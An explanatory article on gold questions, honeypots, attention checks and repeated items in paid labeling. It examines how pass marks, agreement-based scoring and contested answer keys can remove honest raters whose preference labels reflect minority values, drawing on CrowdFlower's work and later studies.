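# Gold questions, honeypots and attention checks when correct preference labels are contested

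## What gold questions, honeypots and attention checks are

Gold questions, honeypots and attention checks are test items that a client mixes into paid labeling work to find out whether the workers are careful. The client knows in advance what a careful worker should answer, so software can grade the answers immediately. The practice began with tasks that have one right answer, such as transcribing a house number from a photograph. AI developers now also use it when they pay people to judge which of two chatbot replies is more helpful or less harmful, though careful people often disagree about this.

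### How a labeling job runs

*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) defines the basic terms. A requester writes a task, a platform publishes it, and workers complete it for a reward. Workers who judge or label items are also called labelers, annotators or raters. Daniel and colleagues define quality as how far the output meets or exceeds the requester's expectations, so the requester is the judge of quality.

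Amazon Mechanical Turk was for years a leading platform of this kind. Kauffman (2026), a former full-time worker, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it launched in late 2005 and had more than 500,000 sign-ups. It closed on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Under the payment rules in Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work*, requesters had a set period to review each submission. Workers were paid if the requester approved the work or didn't respond in time, but not if the requester rejected it. A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rating and could exclude them from later studies, as CloudResearch, a company that serves researchers who recruit online, warns its customers.

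Amazon advised requesters to reject only work that clearly showed no effort, and never to punish a worker for unclear instructions or an honest misreading. Requesters did not always comply. *Taking A HIT* (2016), a study of 437 comments by Mechanical Turk workers, identified rejection as a major risk of the job and traced unfair rejections to poorly designed tasks, unclear instructions, technical errors and malicious requesters. When a requester ties rejection to test items, a careful rater can lose both wages and future work because of a badly written test.

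AI developers also hire raters through contracting firms. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe one such job for OpenAI. A contractor reads a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of replies.

Under either arrangement the requester receives the label but sees little of the work behind it, so a label clicked after five minutes of reading looks the same as one clicked without reading. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* that payment per task rewards rushing. Hourly pay weakens that incentive, but a vendor's productivity quotas can bring it back. Requesters also tend to know little about their workers' backgrounds or credentials, which Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021) treat as a basic problem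 of the field in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*. The requester can't check every answer either, because a requester who already had the truth for each item would not need raters, as Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) observe in *Data Annotation as Measurement*.

Some raters exploit this. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports that a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies said they sometimes chose replies at random and sometimes picked the worst one on purpose. Other contractors lost their jobs for using an AI tool to do the work.

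### Four kinds of test item

Suppose that a rater sees a user's message with two chatbot replies and has to pick the better reply.

A gold question is an item whose answer the requester already knows, mixed into real work to score the rater. When comparing replies, for example, a rater might see a message asking for 17 times 6, with one reply giving 102 and the other 96. The requester's correct answers make up the answer key, and a rater's gold accuracy is the share of gold questions on which they match the key. An experienced rater may well guess that such an easy item is a test.

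A honeypot is a gold question disguised as an ordinary item. The requester might take a real user's request to summarize a landlord's letter and pair it with two summaries of equal length, one of which reverses who pays for repairs. The rater has to read the letter to answer correctly. Some writers use the terms interchangeably, as *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) does, but the distinction matters because some requesters deliberately identify the gold questions and show raters their results as they work. Hettiachchi and colleagues tried five standard methods for improving quality on a task of drawing boxes around faces, and only this "visible gold" helped. With chatbot replies, the same feedback would also teach raters the requester's preferences.

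An attention check tests whether raters are reading, not whether they judge well. One form, the instructed item, tells the rater which answer to select. For example, the middle of a long reply might contain the sentence "This is a check: choose Reply B and mark it slightly better." Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies, sets out its rules in *Why do you need checks in your study?* They permit both instructed items and nonsensical statements, such as a claim to swim across the Atlantic to work every day. In a study of five minutes or longer, a researcher may reject a submission only if the participant fails at least two checks. Prolific has separate rules for comprehension checks, which test whether participants understand the instructions. These checks must come at the start, with the instructions in view and two attempts allowed, and researchers may never reject a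 participant for failing them.

A repeated item needs no answer key because it checks whether a rater's choices are consistent. For example, a rater compares two replies to someone nervous about a wedding speech, then sees the same pair days later with left and right swapped. The requester checks whether the rater picks the same reply both times. Measurement theorists call this consistency test-retest reliability. Few researchers report it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers out of more than 80,000 in a large computational linguistics archive.

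*Quality Control Features*, a manual page for the labeling software Potato, gives sample settings for automatic versions of these checks. With these settings, the software inserts an attention check every ten items, fails any answer that arrives in under three seconds, warns the rater after two failures and blocks the rater after five. It inserts gold questions every twenty items, and by default only the administrator sees the results.

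| Test item | Random clicking | Not reading | Misunderstanding the rules | Poor judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold question | Yes, over several items | Only if the answer takes reading | Only if the answer turns on the rule | Only where the answer is beyond dispute |
| Honeypot | Yes, over several items | Yes | Only if the answer turns on the rule | Only where the answer is beyond dispute |
| Instructed item | Yes, over several items | Yes, at that moment | No | No |
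| Repeated item | Yes, over several items | Partly | No | No, only unsteady judgment |

A rater who clicks at random will get a two-way choice right half the time, so it takes several items to expose them. Repeated items miss anyone with a fixed habit. A rater who always picks the longer reply will be perfectly consistent, and so will a saboteur who always picks the worse one, although the saboteur's accuracy on gold questions would be close to zero. A rater who gives every item to a chatbot would probably do well on easy gold questions. Harvey and colleagues classify that as a problem of identity, because the label may look sensible but the requester was paying for a human preference.

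Passing or failing an instructed item is weak evidence of how attentive a rater is. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* notes that raters can easily tell such checks from real tasks, so they can pass the checks while doing the real tasks badly. Gordon and Cozzolino (2024), in *Checking the Checkers*, found that the most common type of check separated high-attention from low-attention participants very poorly, although every type they examined was related to specific measures of attention. Raters can also fail for innocent reasons. Prolific's *Failed attention checks* points out that real people skip text that seems unnecessary, especially when the check closely resembles the questions around it. Prolific has a commercial interest in defending its participants, but the explanation is plausible for any long and repetitive job.

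### Preference labels and what they train

A preference label is a rater's choice of the better of two or more model responses. Requesters commonly ask about helpfulness, meaning how well the reply serves what the user wants, and harmlessness, meaning whether it avoids causing or assisting harm. The two can conflict. OpenAI's published rules for model behavior (2025) give the example of a user who asks for help in harming another person, where helpfulness alone would favor assisting but avoiding harm would favor refusing. The rules settle that case but leave much else to the rater. One Project Lily guide asked for replies in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and people differ on how much warmth is appropriate.

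Developers commonly use these labels to train a reward model, a neural network that scores replies to a prompt, giving higher scores to replies that people are likely to prefer. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual formula for turning these scores into a predicted preference in 1952, for ranking by paired comparisons. If reply A scores a and reply B scores b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives A about 88%. Training adjusts the network so that the formula gives higher probabilities to the choices raters made. If 70 of 100 raters chose A, the best-fitting lead is about 0.85 points.

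The chatbot then writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for straying far from the original chatbot. (Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the labeled pairs directly.) Careless labels and dissenting labels affect the result differently. Suppose that 90% of attentive raters prefer A, but a fifth of all labels come from random clickers. A then gets only 82% of the labels, and the score lead that best fits them drops from about 2.2 to 1.5. Removing the clickers restores the lead to about 2.2, but also removing the attentive tenth who preferred B would make it larger than the attentive raters' actual views support.

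### Why two raters differ

Suppose a user writes, "How do I get my grandmother to sign the papers?" Reply A explains how to arrange a power of attorney. Reply B asks what the papers are and warns against pressuring an elderly relative. One rater might choose A by mistake, after misreading B as a refusal. Two raters who read carefully might guess differently about the user's intentions, because the message leaves them unclear. Two raters who agree that the intentions are unclear might still weigh the user's convenience against the grandmother's protection differently, which is a difference in values that rereading will not remove.

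Researchers classify the sources of disagreement slightly differently. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as inattention and unclear guidelines, from signal, which arises when the task calls on personal beliefs. Harvey and colleagues divide unclear cases by whether the requester can fix them by rewriting the instructions, which works when the instructions are too thin but not when the item itself lacks necessary information. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds that the sources interact, since people from different groups can read an ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

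Genuine differences appear to be common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, had annotators review their own disagreements. They had initially given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted some differing answers as equally correct, the figure was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that annotators kept their own reading but accepted the other as valid. Annotators may be slow to admit their own mistakes, so the share of error could be somewhat higher than they reported.

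Whether an answer can be wrong also depends on the requester's purpose. Raters in a prescriptive task apply the requester's rules and can get an answer wrong under them, while raters in a descriptive task report their own views, so disagreement is part of the data. Treating every difference as a mistake can cost raters their pay. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who responded to low agreement by rejecting large numbers of annotators without pay, although widespread disagreement more likely pointed to a faulty task.

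### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different raters give the same item the same label. The simplest measure is the percentage of matches, but this can overstate agreement because some matches happen by chance. If two raters each marked 90% of replies "safe" at random, they would still match on 82% of them on average (0.9 × 0.9 for "safe" plus 0.1 × 0.1 for "unsafe"). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two raters actually match on 88% of replies, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle larger groups of raters and items that some of them skipped.

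Potato's manual rates an alpha of 0.8 or more as good and advises the requester to review the guidelines when alpha is between 0.33 and 0.67. That advice suits a task with right answers. On the grandmother's papers, a low alpha might only reflect a real division of opinion, and Harvey and colleagues caution that agreement is not necessarily meaningful for preference judgments. High agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because raters can share a misunderstanding.

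A gold question checks a rater against a known answer instead of against other raters, so it needs an answer that the requester can defend. That limits gold questions to clear-cut items, on which nearly all careful raters agree, and excludes contested items, on which careful raters who understand the task differ. Potato has an option that turns an ordinary item into a gold question once at least three raters have answered it unanimously, which favors clear-cut items. The paid work contains both kinds. A rater who prefers 102 to 96 has shown some attention and some arithmetic, but the requester still has to decide how far to trust that rater on contested items like the grandmother's papers, which have no agreed answer.

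## What a gold score measures when honest raters disagree

A rater loses a point for any answer that differs from the answer key, whether they were careless or thought about the question and disagreed. How often careful raters lose points this way depends on which items the requester puts in the key.

### The arithmetic of a pass mark

Suppose a requester tests raters on ten gold questions, each a choice between two replies, and keeps those who match the key on at least seven. This threshold is realistic, since CrowdFlower, an early labeling company, also used 70%. *MultiProSE* (2025), an Arabic dataset about propaganda and emotion, had a rule that discarded all labels from annotators who scored below 70%.

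If a rater matches the key on each question with probability p, independently of the other questions, the binomial formula gives the chance of passing:

P(pass) = Σ C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), summed over k = 7, 8, 9 and 10

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions the rater gets right. It is 120 for seven, 45 for eight, 10 for nine and 1 for ten. A coin-flipper is equally likely to produce any of the 1,024 possible answer patterns, so the chance of passing is 176/1,024, or 17%. The table compares this with the chances for two careful raters, one facing clear-cut gold and one facing contested gold.

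| Rater | Matches the key on | Passes at 7 of 10 | Passes at 70 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 50% of items | 17% | 0.004% |
| Careful rater, clear-cut gold | 95% of items | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Careful rater, contested gold | 60% of items | 38% | 2.5% |

Lengthening the test to 100 questions screens out raters who answer at random, but it also raises the honest rater's rejection rate on contested gold from 62% to 97.5%. Luck affects the score less on a longer test, so the honest rater's score settles near 60%, which is below the pass mark.

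Lowering the pass mark helps only partly. At 55 out of 100, the honest rater would pass about 87% of the time, but a coin-flipper would pass 18% of the time. Raising the mark on the short test to 8 out of 10 cuts the honest rater's chance of passing to 17%. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, used ten-item qualification tests with a similar pass mark. Crowd raters read exchanges between students and tutors, each labelled with a risk category, and confirmed or rejected the category. Of 33 recruits, 24 passed. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the other nine read carelessly or saw the risks differently.

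### When disagreement follows values

The 60% figure treats a careful rater as undecided on every contested item, but people with settled values are more predictable. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of asking people which color of shirt they like. Those who like blue will also choose blue trousers and hats, just as those who like green will choose green ones, and neither group is more correct. The researchers saw a similar pattern in real labels. Workers who judged whether a picture contained a "fashion related item" fell into three groups whose members gave similar answers, while workers who matched product descriptions did not.

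Suppose 100 careful raters compare chatbot replies. Sixty give more weight to the user's freedom to decide, and forty to protecting other people. On contested items, each rater picks the reply that fits their values 95% of the time and picks the other by mistake 5% of the time. Without screening, the reply that fits the majority's values gets 59% of the labels (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05).

Suppose the requester then screens these raters with ten contested gold questions keyed to the majority view, and passing requires seven matches. Nearly all of the sixty pass. The forty match the key on only 5% of questions, so each has less than one chance in ten million of passing. The raters who remain give 95% of their labels to the majority's reply. In a reward model trained on these labels, that reply's best-fitting lead in score rises from about 0.4 points to 2.9, which represents near unanimity even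 though the original population was split 60 to 40.

The answer key determines which group the test removes, regardless of the groups' sizes. If the key's writer shared the values of the forty, the same test would remove the sixty.

A few contested gold questions can make a careful rater with a minority view fail. If three of ten questions are contested and the rest are clear-cut, such a rater passes 74% of the time, but with four contested questions, only 14%. The choice of gold items therefore matters. *MultiProSE* picked about 400 texts at random from its corpus to serve as gold, so contested texts probably entered the key about as often as they occurred in the corpus. It also told annotators when they got a gold item wrong, so dissenters could also pass by learning the view behind the key and reporting it as their own.

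### The carry-over assumption

A requester can avoid this problem by using only clear-cut gold questions. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), a study of crowd workers over long periods, took this approach. Workers judged whether descriptions fitted images, and the researchers placed three items with known answers in each task of 58 judgments. To keep subjective readings out, they made the wrong descriptions completely wrong, such as "A very tall sailboat" for a picture of a woman in a white dress. They also scored workers over their last 30 known-answer items, so that a single mistake or ambiguous item would not cost anyone their pay.

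With clear-cut gold questions, 99.9% of both groups in the example above would pass, leaving the split of opinion as it was, and 83% of the coin-flippers would be screened out. But the requester is paying for labels on contested items, and a score on easy items like the sailboats is informative about those labels only if raters who are careful on easy items are also careful on hard ones. The checks on preference raters from 2010 to 2026 test this assumption in different ways.

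The assumption can fail in either direction. A rater may spot the easy items, answer them correctly and click at random when two long replies both look reasonable. If a fifth of raters did this, the 59 to 41 split in the example would shrink to about 57 to 43, and their gold accuracy would still be 95%. Another rater may get bored with the easy items and concentrate on the difficult ones.

*Knowing Your Annotator* (Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether performance on tasks with known answers predicts reliability on a subjective task. Ten researchers and ten Mechanical Turk workers used a mouse wheel to track the brightness of a green screen for a minute, then the pitch of a tone for another minute. The experimenters had generated both signals, so they knew the correct answers exactly. The participants then rated how engaged a player seemed in 30 gameplay videos. Scores on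 the short tests predicted, with up to 80% accuracy, who would be reliable on the videos.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The experimenters recruited 25 Mechanical Turk workers and kept the ten who did best on the same two tests, so the study provides little evidence about poor performers. More seriously, they measured reliability on the videos by comparing each person with the median of the others in their group. A careful person with an unusual view of what engagement looks like would have counted as unreliable. A better test would use a sign of care on contested items that doesn't depend on agreement with others, such as giving the same answer when an item is repeated.

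### Scoring raters by their agreement with others

If writing an answer key is the problem, a requester might try to do without one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate when nobody knows the true answers. They worked with patient records, where it is reasonable to assume that a true answer exists because a patient either had a symptom or didn't.

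The algorithm, described in Toloka's *DawidSkene* documentation, alternates between two steps until its estimates settle. One step estimates the probable true answer to each item, giving more weight to raters with low estimated error rates. The other compares each rater's answers with those probable truths and updates the error rates. In a simple version with two possible answers and one accuracy figure per rater, a rater with accuracy a gets a voting weight of ln(a / (1 − a)). That weight is about 2.9 for a rater who is right 95% of the time and zero for one who is right half the time.

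Apply this to the sixty and the forty, on a job where half the items are clear-cut and half are contested. With enough raters per item, the first estimate of the truth is the majority's answer everywhere. A careful minority rater matches it on 95% of the clear-cut items and 5% of the contested ones, an average of 50%. The algorithm therefore gives this rater the same weight as a coin-flipper, which is none. In the next round only the majority's votes count, and their view becomes the estimated truth on every contested item. The requester has written no key, but the majority has supplied one. (Some later methods also pay raters according to comparisons with other raters.)

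The method has worked well where true answers exist. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler note in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* that its estimates of workers' reliability can be almost as good as those made with all the true labels. But they point out that the approach assumes most workers are correct, and that assumption has no clear meaning on a contested item.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 annotators, split 80 to 20 into two groups, and 500 items, and varied the share of items on which the groups held different opinions. Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and several of its descendants recovered the majority's opinions accurately throughout, but increasingly failed to recover the minority's as the share of divisive items grew. Estimates of annotators' competence from one descendant, MACE, correlated only 0.58 with their true competence. The correlation was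 0.81 for the method proposed in *NUTMEG*, which estimates a separate true answer for each group. However, that method requires each annotator's group as an input, and a requester may not know which groupings matter for a given question.

Careless raters do not always stand out in real data. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three filters based on labeling behavior on a set of AI safety ratings and a survey of Mechanical Turk workers. Earlier checks had identified 15% of the safety raters and 19% of the survey participants as spammers. On the survey, no filter ever classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On the safety ratings, two filters did better than removing nobody, but only while they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. Most spammers had answer patterns like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the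 same answer repeatedly. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with others fairly often, so a filter based on agreement can keep that person and remove a thoughtful dissenter.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding other signals, including test questions with unambiguous answers. This is a sensible use of clear-cut gold questions, but it again relies on the carry-over assumption. They also identified spammers partly through attention checks, so their evidence depends somewhat on such tests.

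### How many gold questions to use

Requesters also have to decide how much of each rater's time to spend on gold. Liu and colleagues worked out the trade-off for people who estimate numbers, such as prices. In their basic model, an answer is the true value plus the rater's personal bias plus random noise. The requester averages the gap between the rater's answers and the known answers on k gold questions, and subtracts that bias from the rater's other answers. If each rater gives L labels in total, the average squared error is proportional to

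(1 + 1/k) / (L − k)

Using more gold questions gives a better estimate of the bias but leaves fewer labels for the real work. The best number of gold questions is close to the square root of the total number of labels a rater gives. A rater who gives 100 labels should answer about ten gold questions, and one who gives 10,000 should answer about 100. With 100 labels, using either one gold question or fifty produces roughly two-thirds more error than using ten.

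The calculation requires a known answer from which the requester can measure the gap. Liu and colleagues used store prices for household products and bookmakers' point spreads for American football games. If a requester used the majority's opinion as the known answer to a contested item, a minority rater's values would be counted as bias and the correction would subtract them. The rule also doesn't specify which items to use. A requester who followed it for 10,000 labels, with contested gold and a 70% pass mark, would use the 100-question test that rejects almost every honest rater in the table.

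Requesters can use fewer gold questions if they also learn about raters from the raters' ordinary labels and their model of the raters is right. In a test on simulated data with a deliberately wrong model, the best amount of gold rose to almost half of all labels. A model that assumes one true answer per item is arguably wrong in the same sense when the raters hold two sets of values.

### Applying a policy or reporting a view

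The loss of the forty may not be an error, because the requester is sometimes entitled to a single answer. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that requesters should decide in advance whether raters should apply written rules (a prescriptive task) or report their own views (a descriptive task).

They illustrated the difference with 60 annotators and 200 Twitter posts. Twenty annotators answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another twenty used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The last twenty answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.20 for personal feelings, 0.78 with detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition.

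In the experiment, Röttger and colleagues raised agreement by writing better instructions and removed nobody, so eliminating divergent annotators or labels is only one way to get high agreement scores. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a critical survey of annotation research, claims that such elimination is necessary.

The case for the prescriptive approach is strongest when a company has to act consistently. A social media platform must either remove a post or leave it up, and it can't follow every moderator's conscience. A developer that has decided how its chatbot should treat requests for dangerous information also needs consistency. Outsiders can also read written guidelines and object to them. Under such rules, a gold question can legitimately cover a contested subject. If the guidelines for the grandmother's papers say to ask what the documents are before explaining how to get them signed,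 a rater who picks the immediate explanation has made a mistake. Raters who dislike the rule can still apply it and pass. The resulting labels record the developer's policy, so presenting them as evidence of what people prefer would be misleading.

However, guidelines never cover everything, so gold questions are fair only on the cases that the written rules settle. Röttger and colleagues mention leaked guidelines for Facebook moderators that ran to 300 pages, and observe that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

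A survey of values has no such justification for a contested key, because if it drops people for their opinions, it no longer describes the population being studied. It can still use clear-cut gold questions, since even very subjective topics include some near-unanimous cases. Röttger and colleagues cite research across eight countries in which opinions about sexually explicit language varied widely, but people in all eight saw support for mass murder as very harmful.

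Many safety labels fall between the two approaches. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) notes that two popular datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, supply labels of "safe" or "unsafe" without detailed guidelines. Raters in that position may behave like the group with the short definition, who disagreed about as much as the people reporting personal feelings, and largely over the same posts. A requester who used contested items as gold questions on such a task would be enforcing a policy the raters had never seen.

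## CrowdFlower, 2010 to 2011: building a gold set and watching raters learn it

The hidden tests in today's labeling jobs owe much to CrowdFlower, a San Francisco company that passed its customers' tasks to raters on Mechanical Turk and elsewhere. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) reported how the mix of answers in a gold set affects raters. *Programmatic Gold* (Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues, 2011) described how the company tested raters and how software could produce new gold questions. CrowdFlower later became Figure Eight, which Appen (2019), a larger data-labeling firm, announced it would buy. Appen's manuals still describe much the same testing procedure.

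### How the system scored a rater

Raters first had to answer four training items correctly. They then moved on to real work with gold questions hidden in it. After four gold questions, the software calculated an accuracy score for each rater. It warned raters who scored below one threshold and rejected those who scored below a second, lower threshold. After each miss, raters saw feedback on the error and could contest the answer.

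Other researchers had already hidden gold questions in paid work, but according to Le and colleagues, they used the results afterwards to estimate each rater's error rate. CrowdFlower's software acted while the rater was still working. Le and colleagues attributed bad labels to two kinds of raters, and the software was meant to handle both. It gave feedback to correct honest raters who misunderstood what the requester wanted, and it blocked raters who clicked as fast as they could. Neither group includes raters who understand what the requester wants but disagree with it.

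A score based on four questions is crude. Under CrowdFlower's 70% pass mark, a rater could miss one question but not two. On two-way choices, a rater guessing at random would pass this first check 31% of the time. A careful rater who matches a contested answer key on 60% of items would pass only 48% of the time.

### Which answers the gold set should contain

Le and colleagues noticed that raters were learning both the rules of the task and which answer was most common from the gold questions. A rater who wants to finish quickly and notices that 80% of the correct answers are A can choose A every time. Honest raters also come to expect A and may overlook the exceptions.

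To measure the effect, the researchers had raters sort product search results from a large online retailer into four categories. A result was "Matching" if it fitted the most likely intent of the search, such as an actual iPhone for the search "iphone". An iPhone case was "Not Matching" because it was relevant but probably not what the shopper wanted. The other two categories were "Off Topic" and "Spam". Experts from the retailer had already judged the results, which gave the researchers an answer key.

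The researchers ran five versions of the job at the same time on Mechanical Turk and assigned raters to them at random. The versions differed only in their training questions. All had the same instructions, pay and layout, and 82.67% of the test results in each were "Not Matching". Raters had to get through 20 training questions before they could start, then saw five more for every 20 ordinary results. Of the 255 people who opened the job, 149 did the training and 116 passed, and the 33 who failed were not paid.

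| Version | Training answers "Matching" | Training answers "Not Matching" | Average accuracy of individual raters | Precision on "Not Matching" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7% | 8% | 69.0% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 58% | 23.3% | 70.8% | 89.5% |
| 3 | 45.3% | 47.3% | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 56% | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 12.7% | 84% | 79.0% | 91.5% |

Individual accuracy was highest in version 5, where the training answers had nearly the same skew as the test. But accuracy is a poor guide here, since anyone who answered "Not Matching" every time would have scored 82.67%, higher than the average rater's score in every version. Precision, the share of a rater's "Not Matching" labels that were correct, was highest in version 3, where the two main answers were almost equally common. Taking the majority answer of five raters for each result also worked best in version 3, where it was right 87.67%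 of the time, compared with 85% in version 5.

Le and colleagues concluded that training questions should not make raters expect any particular answer. The evidence for this is modest. Only 17 to 37 raters passed the training in each version, the gap between the two best-known majority scores is under three percentage points, and the paper gives no margins of error. The share of "Off Topic" training answers also varied, from 3.3% to 19.3%, so more changed between versions than the balance of the two main answers. Still, the advice is easy to follow, and Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* repeats it, recommending about as many "yes" answers as "no" answers for yes-or-no questions.

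Gold questions for chatbot replies would need to balance how often refusing is correct, as well as whether the correct reply appears on the left or right. Suppose a requester builds gold questions from dangerous requests, and refusing is correct in nine cases out of ten. Raters could learn from the feedback that refusing is usually right and apply this to the contested items, where the requester wanted their own judgment. A balanced set would also need clear cases where refusing is wrong, such as a request for instructions on boiling an egg.

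### Programmatic gold

Writing gold questions by hand is slow, and a long job needs many of them. Appen recommends 50 to 100 for a job and shows each one to a rater only once. Suppose a requester has 50, uses ten in an entry quiz and puts one on every page of five items. The remaining 40 cover 40 pages with four ordinary items each, so a rater can label only 160 ordinary items before the gold runs out. For one rater to label 1,000, the requester would need 260 gold questions.

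Oleson and colleagues proposed generating gold questions automatically. The software collects items that raters all agreed on, alters them to create a known error, and attaches feedback explaining that error. Suppose raters are checking restaurant listings against the restaurants' websites, and all agree that one listing is correct. The software could change the city in that listing and store "incorrect" as the answer. A rater who compares only the restaurant's name will miss the change and then see a message explaining that the restaurant is in another city. The requester can choose alterations that target mistakes raters often make. By mixing altered and unaltered listings, the requester can also control how often each answer is correct, which addresses the problem that Le and colleagues found.

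Starting from items with complete agreement favors clear-cut items, as does Potato's option for turning unanimous items into gold. In the earlier example of careful raters whose values split 60 to 40, five raters would all agree on about 77% of clear-cut items but only about 8% of contested ones. In a job with equal numbers of both, roughly nine in ten of the items available for alteration would be clear-cut.

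The paper reports two experiments. In the first, accuracy was 88% without gold questions and 99% with them. In the second, the researchers started with ten handmade gold questions and used programmatic gold to expand the set. Hettiachchi and colleagues summarize the outcome as more gold per ordinary question, and therefore high-quality data, at no extra cost. The size of the accuracy improvement in the second experiment is less certain because the paper's text and table give different baselines.

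Researchers still plant known errors, including in tasks where no exact answer is correct. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) asked Mechanical Turk workers to score translations from 0 to 100. Because no translation has one correct score, the researchers made damaged copies of some translations by replacing random words. These copies and some exact repeats made up about 20% of each batch of 100 items. A reliable rater should score a damaged copy clearly lower than the original and give a repeat about the same score. Fewer than one in five raters met this standard, whether they read the translations or listened to them.

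This method could suit comparisons between chatbot replies, where the requester only needs to know which version is worse. For example, if software alters a summary of a landlord's letter to reverse who pays for repairs, careful raters should prefer the original summary, whatever their taste in style.

But being able to spot obvious damage does not make someone a good judge of finer differences. When Haq and colleagues ranked the translation systems using only scores from raters who passed, a human translation still came last in both the reading and listening versions, which is evidence against the carry-over assumption. They had expected it to come first, and they suggest that crowd raters favor literal translations that stay close to the reference text.

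In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 people to mark errors in short AI-written hotel highlights. In one check, the text praised the view across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Despite a bonus for passing two such checks, only 24% of raters passed. Many raters marked correct text as wrong, especially when they had to search a long description for the relevant fact. Two AI models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, passed the check, so an item like this would not catch a rater who had a chatbot do the work. The researchers concluded that crowdwork is unsuitable for tasks that combine long texts with potentially subjective judgments, which many comparisons of chatbot replies do.

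Even so, test items remain standard in translation research. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) presents evaluation software with built-in interactive tutorials and attention checks. The 2026 General Translation task at WMT, a long-running machine translation conference, uses this software.

### How raters learned the gold

A hidden test works only while raters can't tell it from ordinary work. Oleson and colleagues reported that accuracy fell from 97% in the first job of a series to 85% in the fourth as raters learned the gold questions.

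Repetition was one cause. If a job has ten gold questions and one item in five is a test, a rater who labels 500 items will see each gold question ten times. Small sets make this worse because each question comes round more often. Visible differences also give tests away, for example when the gold items come from an older batch or look tidier than the rest. (With chatbot replies, gold can stand out because a newer model now writes the ordinary replies, or because the gold violation is blatant.)

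A rater can pass by recognizing only some of the gold questions. Suppose a rater recognizes 40% of them and flips a coin on everything else. If every question has two choices, the rater gets that 40% right and half of the remaining 60%, for an average score of 70%, which meets CrowdFlower's pass mark. Half of the rater's ordinary labels are wrong, if those items have right answers. Gold accuracy is therefore least informative for the raters who have done the most work, because they have had the most chances to learn the gold questions.

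Le and colleagues already worried about this in 2010. CrowdFlower had run their search task many times, and about 80% of the results in earlier runs were "Matching". Returning raters could have learned the training answers or come to expect the same skew. The researchers therefore designed the experiment around "Not Matching" results and used training questions that had never appeared on any crowdsourcing platform.

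Recognizing gold questions probably does not explain every decline of this kind. In the 2021 face-labeling experiments, Hettiachchi and colleagues found that raters' work got worse as they labeled more images, even in the baseline group, which had no gold questions to learn. Fatigue or boredom may also have contributed to CrowdFlower's falling accuracy.

Requesters can refresh the gold set or cap each rater's work. Refreshing costs money if people write the questions, which makes programmatic gold more attractive. A cap limits how often a rater sees the same question, but the requester then has to recruit more people and loses experienced raters. Appen's current system combines the two approaches. Each rater sees a test question only once and by default has to stop when the questions run out. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* also describes a setting that withholds the answer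 after a test question, so raters never find out they were tested. This makes the questions harder to share, but it also keeps raters from learning from their mistakes.

These measures matter because, as Hettiachchi and colleagues warn in a survey, raters can pool information to identify a job's gold questions, which makes the questions ineffective as checks.

### Telling raters which items were tests

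Visible gold deals with recognition differently, because the requester reveals each test as soon as the rater has answered it. The rater still doesn't know beforehand that the question is a test, and the feedback then serves as training.

For their box-drawing task, Hettiachchi and colleagues used 140 photographs, each containing one to fourteen faces. They scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. A missed face scored zero. After a gold image, raters saw the correct boxes next to their own, along with the faces they had missed.

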